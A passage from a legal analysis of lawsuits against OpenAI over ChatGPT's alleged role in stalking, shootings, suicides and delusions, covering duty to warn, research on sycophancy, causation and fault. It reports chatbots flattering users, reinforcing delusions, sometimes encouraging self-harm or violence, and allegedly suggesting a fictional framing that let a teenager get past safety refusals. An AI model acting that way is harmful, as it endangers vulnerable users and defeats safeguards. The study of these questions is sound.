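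After Doe sued, OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's emailed reply to her in November, if that email is genuine. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account blocked until May 6 and give her lawyers the chat logs. Doe had also asked for notice if the man tried to use ChatGPT again, according to Volokh's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*. Kahn's order was a temporary emergency measure and didn't decide whether OpenAI had owed her a duty.

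### The shootings in Florida and British Columbia

Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. She sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information he could use to plan the attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment (Law Commentary, *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*).

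OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360. Joshi answered that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She seems to have no equivalent of Doe's complaint or the August ban. Unless the company's records show that someone noticed the gunman, she will have to rely on ChatGPT's responses to him and on what OpenAI knew about its users in general.

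The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have much better evidence that OpenAI knew about a particular user. A suit covered in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". Staff discussed calling the police but decided against it, and the company closed the account. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after she killed eight people on February 10, 2026. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

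OpenAI first argued in September that Canadian courts should hear these cases. In a later motion, it denied having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). If California law applies, *Thompson* will be a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs, because the court in that case refused to require a warning even to the police, and nothing public shows that Van Rootselaar had named a victim or a school by June 2025.

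The company also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support its claim that the model behaved responsibly. They also mean that its systems detected a problem with one person's requests more than 1,800 times, and the plaintiffs will surely ask why nobody acted on that. The answer may depend on how many of the refusals came from the second account. After the shooting, Sam Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but his apology doesn't establish a legal duty.

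### Knowing about a tendency and knowing about a user

OpenAI could have learned from Sharma's and Moore's papers that its models flatter people and sometimes encourage delusions. That knowledge supports a claim that the company should have changed the model or warned everyone who used it. But to know that Doe's former boyfriend was stalking her, the company needed notice about him, which the papers could not provide.

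| Case | Alleged notice about the user | Who was in danger | Could the company have identified them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | 377 messages flagged by software | The user | Yes |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | Account flagged 38 times in five weeks | The user | Yes |
| *Doe* | Ban and restoration, then a complaint from the victim | His former girlfriend | Yes, by November 13, 2025 |
| Florida State University | Apparently none before the attack | People on campus | OpenAI says no |
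| Tumbler Ridge | Ban after review by staff | Relatives and people at a school | Probably not in June 2025 |

Lior gives the figure for Gavalas in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*. When the user is the person in danger, the limit in *Thompson* isn't a problem, because the company knows whose account it is. But in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide. The parents of a young woman who had killed herself said that her psychiatrist should have warned them. The court held that he didn't have to break her confidence, though he could still be liable for treating her carelessly. The Raines might therefore do better to argue that OpenAI should have changed how ChatGPT responded to Adam than that it should have called his parents.

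Research can make notice about a user more significant. A flag on a delusional man's account might not seem urgent to a company that believes its chatbot will calm him. By August 2025, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o could miss signs of delusion, so it had less reason to assume that restoring his account was harmless.

### Privacy and false alarms

A broad duty to report users would have drawbacks. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and some would stop if they thought the police might read them. Justice Clark made a similar objection in his dissent in *Tarasoff*, predicting that patients would avoid treatment and that violence might increase. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which proposes a mandatory reporting law, reports that OpenAI has also warned about police visiting people who have done nothing illegal. Such a visit can frighten someone who is already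 unstable.

False alarms could also far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users are about to attack someone. Software that catches 90 of them and has a false alarm rate of only one in 10,000 would still flag about 70,000 innocent people, nearly 800 for every attacker it finds. These numbers are invented, but any search for something so rare has this problem. The Walrus' *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* argues that chatbots are much worse at recognizing real danger than people assume.

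Supporters of reporting reply that experts should examine the flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. If reviewers dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 72 of the 90 real ones, they would still report about ten innocent people for every attacker. Doe's case suggests that reviewers can also dismiss a real danger. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should decide which threats are credible, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). OpenAI didn't report Van Rootselaar in June 2025 because it saw no "imminent, credible" plan.

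Privacy law is only a limited obstacle to warnings. The Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on the subject, lets a provider disclose messages voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Judge Jacqueline Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, found in December 2026 that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT.

In *Tarasoff*, Justice Tobriner accepted that therapists often predict violence wrongly. He required only reasonable care, so a therapist who made a sensible judgment would not be liable merely because it turned out to be wrong. A court could apply the same standard to OpenAI's reviewers.

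A company can also protect people without calling the police or telling anyone what a user wrote. It can close the account, look for a replacement account, or stop the model from writing reports about a named person. In November 2025, Doe asked OpenAI only to ban the man and discuss the problem with her.

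## How strong is the evidence that sycophancy harms people?

Doe's former boyfriend might have stalked her without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI can make a version of this argument in each of these cases, because a negligent company is liable only for harm it caused. When the harm is an illness, courts usually ask first whether the product can cause that kind of harm in anyone (general causation), and then whether it did so in the plaintiff (specific causation).

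Clarence Borel could prove that asbestos dust damages the lungs, which doctors already knew, and that it had damaged his, since he had worked with it for 33 years. Michael Lines has the harder task of showing that an agreeable chatbot can deepen a delusion and that GPT-4o deepened his, even though he already had bipolar disorder.

Foreseeability takes less proof than causation. Under *Bigbee*, a harm can be foreseeable without being probable, but a plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. A landlord who hears that a balcony creaks should inspect it, even if no one has proved that it is unsafe. If a tenant later falls, the creaking helps show that the landlord was careless, but the tenant still has to prove that he fell because the balcony gave way.

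Østergaard's 2023 editorial is a warning, but it can't prove what ChatGPT did to anyone. Evidence of causation can be published after the injury, and most of the useful work dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Experiments on ordinary users

The best experiments study effects much milder than psychosis. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or criticized them.

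Afterward, the people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read a single reply about an imagined quarrel. Telling some readers that a human had written the reply did not significantly change the effects.

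Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so they can attribute the difference to the replies. Their flattering chatbot approved of users' behavior about as often as commercial models do. The effect persisted after they accounted for personality, demographics and familiarity with AI, which weakens the idea that sycophancy affects only people who are already ill.

However, some of the difference may have come from the critical chatbot. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They didn't include a neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The effect they found, being too sure of yourself in a quarrel, also isn't an illness. Participants reported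 their intentions right after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologized.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) is more directly about false beliefs. In its online experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to a chatbot. If the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "rising even numbers", a chatbot that offers only examples like 4, 6, 8 will make him surer of his guess without teaching him anything. A popular chatbot's default behavior had much the same effect, leaving people more confident but no closer to the truth. This partly answers the objection that Cheng's instructions were artificial, although being wrong about a puzzle is very different from believing that strangers are following you.

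OpenAI helped run one of the longer trials. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

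But the researchers didn't control how long people talked to the chatbot, so growing loneliness may have led people to talk more. The study had no group without a chatbot and didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbot was. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for less than 28, while Adam Raine was allegedly having more than 300 chats a day by the end of his life.

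The trial was also too small to detect rare but severe harm. If chatbots triggered psychosis in one user in 10,000 (a hypothetical rate), a trial of 981 people would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including a case. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analyzed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average across all users could easily hide serious harm to those few.

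The trial may help the Raines more in proving what OpenAI knew than in proving causation. Four of its authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper is dated March 25, 2025, 17 days before Adam died. By then, people at the company knew that heavy use was associated with loneliness and dependence.

OpenAI can reply that chatbots also help people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, compared with a waiting list. The trial is a good argument for the benefits of a design, but it is less useful on causation, since a medicine that helps most patients can still injure some.

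### How agreement can produce a false belief

The simulation by Chandra and colleagues suggests how flattery might lead to a delusion. In it, a user starts out 50 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, when in the model they are safe. In each round she states an opinion at random, weighted by her belief, so if she is 70 percent sure they are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time. The chatbot then looks at two facts, such as news headlines, and reports one to her, truthfully or not. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth. She updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

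An alarming headline is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. The first raises her belief from 50 to 60 percent, and the second raises it to 69 percent. A reassuring headline has the opposite effect. Once she has heard 12 more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, she passes 99 percent, the point at which Chandra's team counts her as deluded.

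A sycophantic chatbot can get her there without lying. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it picks an alarming headline if either of the two is alarming. When she says they are safe, it mentions an alarming one only if it has nothing else. With the researchers' settings, the chances work out as follows:

| What she says | Chance that an impartial chatbot reports an alarming headline | Chance that a truthful sycophant does |
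|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are dangerous | 40% | 64% |
| Vaccines are safe | 40% | 16% |

At first she is equally likely to express either opinion, so the sycophantic chatbot shows her alarming headlines no more often than the impartial one would. But once she is more than about 71 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she sees more alarming headlines than reassuring ones. Three alarming headlines in a row at the start are enough to make her that sure. Each alarming headline makes her more likely to repeat the false opinion, and when she does, the chatbot shows her another. Every headline is true, but she treats them as a random sample when the chatbot has been choosing them to match her opinion.

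Chandra's team also tried a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It deluded fewer users than the sycophant that made things up to please them, so error alone doesn't account for the result. A user who knew about sycophancy could easily spot a chatbot that flattered her constantly, and was at greater risk from one that flattered her in half its replies or fewer. She also had more trouble with a sycophant that told only the truth than with one that made things up, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

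The simulation is limited as evidence about patients. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds. She has no family, never loses sleep and can't become manic. Enough good evidence would also change her mind, whereas a clinical delusion persists despite it. The simulation therefore explains how a reasonable person could become badly misinformed, which is only part of how someone becomes ill. The researchers chose its settings somewhat arbitrarily, so nobody can use it to estimate how many real users are at risk.

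### Patients and their conversations

Evidence about people who did become ill is mostly descriptive. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues concluded in *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models* (*The Lancet Psychiatry*, 2026) that chatbots might validate or amplify delusions, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis. Hamilton Morrin, a London psychiatrist, had seen this in patients and then reviewed media reports of similar cases, according to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. Journalists look for dramatic stories, so such a review can't show how common the problem is. Morrin also said it was not yet clear whether AI can trigger a new psychosis rather than worsen an existing one, according to Statement's *Scientists warn chatbots may deepen psychosis* (2026).

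Individual case reports give more detail but usually involve several possible causes. One describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chatbot had told her, "You're not crazy." She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants. She recovered on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after stopping the medication, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. The relapse would be much stronger evidence of harm from the chatbot if her medication and stimulant use had not also changed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but it attributes the illness itself to drugs.

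The largest American clinical study so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis, or about one in 7,700. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and to have set off symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

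Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues think the early phase of the illness may make people especially vulnerable. It's also possible that doctors ask more about a patient's recent life when they see the psychosis for the first time.

Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. This fits the sycophancy theory, but it could also be because ChatGPT's audience grew and doctors began hearing about chatbot delusions. The researchers say their design cannot establish causation. They had doctors' notes but not the patients' conversations. They probably also missed cases, since doctors who never ask about chatbots won't record their use. A similar search of Danish psychiatric notes found 38 patients whom chatbots may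 have harmed.

Moore and colleagues studied chatbot conversations without access to participants' medical records. The 19 participants, or in some cases their relatives, supplied 391,562 messages, mostly from chats with GPT-4o. Another AI model labeled the messages and agreed with human reviewers about 78 percent of the time. Participants expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. When participants expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts a third of the time, although the figure is 17 percent in one passage of the paper.

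The people Moore's team studied had come forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the team left out logs that showed no delusions. The study had no comparison group, so the high rate of sycophancy in these chats may not be unusual. The team also counted some fairly innocent behavior as sycophantic, including summarizing what the user had just said, which good therapists also do. To connect sycophancy with harm, researchers would need to compare these logs with those of similar people who were not harmed.

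*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a follow-up to the chat-log study, examines who was influencing whom. About 15 percent of the users' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 29 percent of the chatbots'. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fit the conversations significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This is evidence against the simplest defense, that ChatGPT merely echoed people who were already delusional. But a better fit doesn't prove causation, since a person's worsening mania could also make it look as if the chatbot and user were encouraging each other.

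### What OpenAI's weekly figures mean

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) describes changes the company made with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. Another 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million who might be planning suicide.

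Figures like these would exist even if chatbots were harmless. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, more than 2.6 million of them would have it, several times the number OpenAI detected. The comparison is rough, since many people with schizophrenia show no sign of it in a given week and OpenAI's software makes mistakes. But it shows why a large count, though evidence of exposure, can't by itself establish causation.

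To show causation, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use a sycophantic chatbot, and no one has published such a comparison. Suppose, using invented rates, that 200 of every million nonusers and 300 of every million heavy users develop psychosis in a year. If the groups are otherwise alike, the chatbot accounts for 100 of the 300 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular case is one third. If 500 heavy users per million became ill, it would account for 300 of the 500 cases, or 60 percent. This is why some courts look for a doubling of the risk when a plaintiff relies on statistics alone.

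Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013 percent is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.07 percent is a share of users in one week. Bergson and colleagues say that their rate "converges" with OpenAI's, but the two measure such different things that even identical rates would not confirm each other.

OpenAI's figures are better evidence of what the company knows than of harm from sycophancy. It has known since October 2025 at the latest that very large numbers of vulnerable people use its models every week, which makes it hard to call such users unforeseeable.

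### What an expert witness would have to establish

Jurors can't be expected to know whether a chatbot can worsen psychosis, so the families will need experts. In *Lyons* and the other federal cases, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence will require the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

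In San Francisco, Judge Schulman will apply *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental-implant company with profits of about $100,000 a year wanted an expert to testify that it had lost hundreds of millions of dollars because the university mishandled a clinical trial. The Supreme Court of California upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. Judges must exclude expert opinions that are speculative or go beyond the material they are based on, but they may not exclude an expert just because they find the other side's more persuasive.

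Weak evidence of causation can end a case before trial. In the *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), a California appeals court upheld the exclusion of testimony from a cardiologist who had relied on a single large trial to say that a diabetes drug could cause heart failure. The plaintiffs had no other expert on general causation, so they lost.

The chatbot plaintiffs' experts would therefore be wise to make modest claims. A psychiatrist could probably testify that a chatbot's agreement can worsen a delusion someone already has. The Vanderbilt records, the chat logs and the experiments on confidence all support this, and therapists have long avoided endorsing patients' delusions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism in which sycophancy and invented facts interact with a user's existing vulnerabilities, though they call it provisional.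 OpenAI's lawyers will surely quote the statement in *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, that the evidence "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". A judge might still treat that as a disagreement among experts for the jury to resolve.

An expert would have more trouble testifying that chatbots can make healthy people psychotic, given the three Vanderbilt patients and Morrin's own uncertainty. The evidence on suicide is even weaker, because no experiment or population study has shown that sycophantic replies make suicide more likely. The Raines' expert would have to rely on what clinicians know about suicidal teenagers and on what ChatGPT told Adam.

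To assess specific causation, experts usually list the plausible causes of an illness and consider which fit the patient. The chatbot plaintiffs have better records than Borel did, because ChatGPT's logs contain every reply and the time it arrived, whereas nobody had measured how much dust Borel breathed each day. A psychiatrist could check whether Lines grew more certain after reading GPT-4o's reply that his experience was a spiritual awakening, and compare the dates with his sleep, medication and earlier episodes. Since California law requires only that the chatbot be a substantial factor, the expert wouldn't have to say that it was the sole cause.

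The expert would also have to connect the harm to sycophancy in particular, if that is the alleged defect. Spending whole nights talking to any chatbot could worsen mania through lost sleep alone. Researchers can't ethically settle whether sycophancy contributes to the harm by giving delusional people a sycophantic chatbot.

In April 2025, OpenAI gave hundreds of millions of people a more sycophantic model and withdrew it within days, which came close to being an accidental experiment on whether sycophancy harms people. Its records might show whether signs of psychosis or suicidal planning rose and then fell. A few days is a short time for a delusion to develop, so the replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 that August might be more informative. OpenAI has published how much the models' replies improved, but apparently not whether fewer users became ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers can ask for that data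 before trial.

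## Does the user's own act or earlier illness break the chain?

Even if OpenAI's data showed that GPT-4o made suicidal users worse, the company could argue that the person who died made the final choice. American courts long treated suicide almost automatically as a superseding cause, a later act that relieves the defendant of liability.

### The older rule and its exceptions

Justin Tate's widow and children said that the defendants had threatened and accused him in front of friends, relatives and business associates to humiliate him, until he became mentally disturbed and killed himself. No California appeals court had yet decided whether anyone could be liable for such a death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), Duniway suggested that the older rule against liability came partly from English common law, which treated suicide as a felony and punished it by taking the dead person's property.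 Suicide has never been a crime in California, so he felt free to write a new rule.

Under that rule, a defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the victim chose to die and nobody could have foreseen it. The rule is unlikely to help the chatbot plaintiffs because it requires intent to cause distress, and the research shows models learning to please their users.

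If the defendant was only careless, a suicide breaks the chain when the victim could have decided against it, but not when he acted on an "uncontrollable impulse" arising from a mental illness that the defendant's carelessness caused. Duniway thought it made no difference whether the victim understood what he was doing, as long as he couldn't stop himself.

Michael Lines allegedly attempted suicide during a long delusion, so his claim fits this rule fairly well, but he must show that GPT-4o contributed to the impulse and that his bipolar disorder wasn't the whole explanation. Adam Raine's parents have a harder case because he had attempted suicide before and allegedly spent some of his last days planning his death with ChatGPT's help. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied the California rule to a 14-year-old who killed himself after a vice principal threatened him with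 punishment. The boy's mother lost, partly because he had taken the time to write a note.

The Raines can answer that planning doesn't prove self-control. Duniway relied on an earlier pension case in which a man killed himself about nine years after an injury. The court in that case accepted that he usually behaved rationally but still found that an insane impulse had caused his death.

Even a voluntary suicide doesn't break the chain when the defendant had a special duty to the person who died. Duniway gave the example of a hospital that fails to guard a suicidal patient. He also mentioned saloonkeepers, whom some state laws made liable to the family of a customer they had served too much alcohol.

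OpenAI will point out that it has no custody of its users. In the church counseling case, *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, Lucas (1988) wrote that California had required defendants to prevent a foreseeable suicide only when they had a special relationship with the person, as a hospital does with its patients. Knowing of the danger was not enough to create such a relationship.

Lucas also called the connection between the pastors' conduct and Kenneth Nally's death "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks, and the pastors had arranged or encouraged many of those visits. His parents had refused to have him admitted to a psychiatric hospital. Justice Kaufman disagreed about duty but also rejected the claim, because he didn't think the pastors had caused the death.

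OpenAI can compare ChatGPT's referrals to crisis services with the pastors' encouragement to see doctors. But the Raines allege in their complaint that Adam told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would stop him, and that it urged him not to leave one.

### When the suicide is the risk itself

A security company that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is what made leaving it unlocked careless. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, as explained in Open Casebook, an online collection of law textbooks, another person's negligent or criminal act doesn't supersede the defendant's negligence if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant negligent.

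The *Restatement (Third)* drops the term "superseding cause" but reaches much the same result. Section 29 keeps the usual proximate-cause limit, and section 34 applies it when someone else's independent act also helped cause the harm. The question is therefore whether the last act was one of the dangers the defendant should have guarded against, and no longer whether it was voluntary.

This approach favors the families if they describe the carelessness precisely. Telling a suicidal person that his despair makes sense is dangerous mainly because he may act on it, so his suicide is the risk that made the reply careless. If the families instead call it careless to train a model to be agreeable, OpenAI could argue that a suicide is too remote from the many other risks such training creates, most of which are mild.

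Duniway left open whether a voluntary suicide would relieve a careless defendant of liability if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. Nothing Tate's family had alleged required him to decide. He noted that a foreseeable act by a third person usually doesn't relieve the defendant, and thought the same might arguably be true of the victim's own act. If Judge Schulman follows that suggestion, evidence that OpenAI should have expected suicides would also help defeat its argument that the user's choice broke the chain of causation.

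Washington State's highest court recently moved in this direction. The families of four people, one of them 17, sued Amazon for selling a product that each had used to end their life. In 2024 the Washington Court of Appeals ordered the suits dismissed (*Ruth Scott v. Amazon.com*), reasoning that sellers had no duty to protect buyers from intentional misuse and that the suicides broke the chain of causation. The state's supreme court unanimously reversed in February 2026, and Justice Whitener, in *Scott v. Amazon.com*, rejected the idea that suicide automatically bars such a claim. Nevada's courts had recently taken a similar step.

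The Washington decision doesn't bind a California judge, and the families still have to prove their case. But Amazon was a seller with no custody of its customers, so it is a closer parallel to OpenAI than a psychiatric hospital is.

### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

OpenAI responded to the Raines' suit on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law, it said that a full reading of Adam's chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. In the filing, which Futurism quotes, OpenAI argued in the alternative that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the event, Adam's misuse had caused or contributed to the harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing".

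OpenAI first argues that Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. That is relevant to factual cause, since he might have died even without ChatGPT. But the Raines need only show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, and an earlier risk doesn't rule that out. OpenAI learned of this history from Adam's chats, so he had described it to the system that his parents say should have responded more carefully.

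The company also says that Adam got detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI platform and a website about it. This could be a good answer to a claim that ChatGPT gave him information he couldn't otherwise have found. It is a weaker answer to the claims about sycophancy, because reading the same facts on a website is different from having a chatbot tell him for months that it understood him better than his family did.

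MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored his cries for help. If a jury believed that and blamed his parents, it could reduce their award. But a depressed teenager's account of his family may not be accurate, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to see them that way. In those messages, he was also telling OpenAI's system that he felt he had nobody else.

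OpenAI's best evidence that it took care is that ChatGPT referred Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. Jurors will also want to know what else ChatGPT told him. According to the Raines' original complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. A referral does less good if the next message makes the user less likely to follow it. The referrals also make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, since its system had detected signs of it more than 100 times.

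Last, OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms of use. He was under 18 and didn't have his parents' permission, the rules forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and he got around its safety measures, according to Gizmodo. He did this partly by saying he was developing a fictional character.

These are all foreseeable misuses. Teenagers ignore age rules, and people in crisis are unlikely to read a usage policy. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, so the terms may not have bound Adam. The argument about the fictional character might have been stronger if he had come up with the idea himself. But Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given him the idea by telling him it could discuss suicide for "writing or world-building".

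### Dividing the fault

OpenAI could lose the argument about superseding cause and still pay much less than the full loss. Section 1714 of the Civil Code makes people responsible for their carelessness "except so far as" the injured person brought the injury on themselves. Since 1975, California courts have read those words as a reason to reduce an award rather than refuse one, as in the Ralphs case. The same principle has applied to strict product liability since 1978. Jurors would judge a 16-year-old by what they could reasonably expect of someone his age.

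Other people's fault can also reduce what a defendant owes. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, a defendant pays only its own share of noneconomic losses, such as the loss of a son's companionship. It may still have to pay for economic losses that another wrongdoer helped cause.

Suppose a family loses $2 million in financial support and $8 million in companionship. The jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the chatbot company, 30 percent on the user and 20 percent on a website he also visited. The company could owe up to $1.4 million for the lost financial support, after a deduction for the user's share, and $4 million for the lost companionship, a total of $5.4 million. If the jury had put the website's 20 percent on the company instead, it could have owed up to $7 million. OpenAI therefore has reason to mention the other AI platform and the website, even if neither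 broke the chain of causation.

*Tate* complicates this division because Duniway thought it would be "anomalous" to blame someone for an involuntary act the defendant had caused. Under his rule, a voluntary suicide ends the claim against a careless defendant, while an involuntary one shouldn't reduce the award. A court that instead asked whether the suicide was foreseeable could let the jury divide the fault.

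Some courts refuse to divide fault when the defendant's job was to prevent self-harm. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court wouldn't let a hospital's staff blame a suicidal patient for hurting herself while in their care. OpenAI never took on that job for all its users, though Lines alleges that the company advertised something like it.

### Users who were already ill

In negligence law, a defendant takes the victim as found. A careless driver who hits a man with brittle bones has to pay for all the fractures, even if most people would only have been bruised. The rule also covers mental illness. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp.* (1970), a 14-year-old girl developed schizophrenia soon after a minor car accident that left her physically unhurt. A federal appeals court held that she could recover if the accident had set off the illness in someone already vulnerable to it,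 but that the jury could reduce the award if she would probably have become ill anyway.

Lines can use this rule to answer the argument that he already had bipolar disorder. If GPT-4o made his illness worse, OpenAI would be liable for the worsening but not for the existing disorder. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate may need the rule too, because police reports recorded drinking and suicide threats from late 2018, years before he used ChatGPT.

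But the rule governs only how much harm a defendant pays for, not whether the defendant was careless. Bad driving endangers everyone on the road, whereas a flattering reply does most people little harm. If sycophancy seriously injures only a vulnerable minority, the plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI should have considered the risk to that minority.

In *Haley v. London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen laid a long-handled hammer across the pavement to keep people away from their trench. The hammer was enough warning for anyone who could see it, but John Haley was blind. He tripped over it despite using his white stick properly, and the fall left him deaf. The House of Lords held the board liable. About one person in 500 was blind, and blind people often walked alone in London, so the board should have expected one to come along. A light fence would have protected him.

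OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about one user in 1,400 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is a smaller share than in *Haley*, but far more people. The estimates came after most of the injuries, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could have known without them that some users had serious mental illnesses.

It was less obvious that an agreeable chatbot would endanger vulnerable users. In 2023, Østergaard identified people prone to psychosis as a group that might be at risk, and in Williams's 2024 experiment a model learned to single out a vulnerable 2 percent of simulated users. For delusional users, these papers probably do much to show that the danger was foreseeable, though neither proved that GPT-4o had harmed anyone. Adam's parents would do better to cite OpenAI's own rules on talking to suicidal users.

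### When a deluded user attacks someone else

The difficulty for Suzanne Adams's estate is that her son killed her. A defendant has to expect other people's carelessness more often than their crimes, and California courts are especially reluctant to hold someone responsible for failing to prevent a murder. Adams herself made no choice that could break the chain, and she had no illness that made her more vulnerable to flattery.

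In 1999 a man deliberately drove his car through a chain-link fence and into a preschool playground in Costa Mesa, California, killing two children. The parents argued that anyone could have foreseen a car coming through that fence. In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), the Supreme Court of California held that the test was whether the school could have foreseen a crime like this, and that it could not have. In *Bigbee*, by contrast, a jury could decide whether the phone companies should have foreseen a drunk driver hitting their booth.

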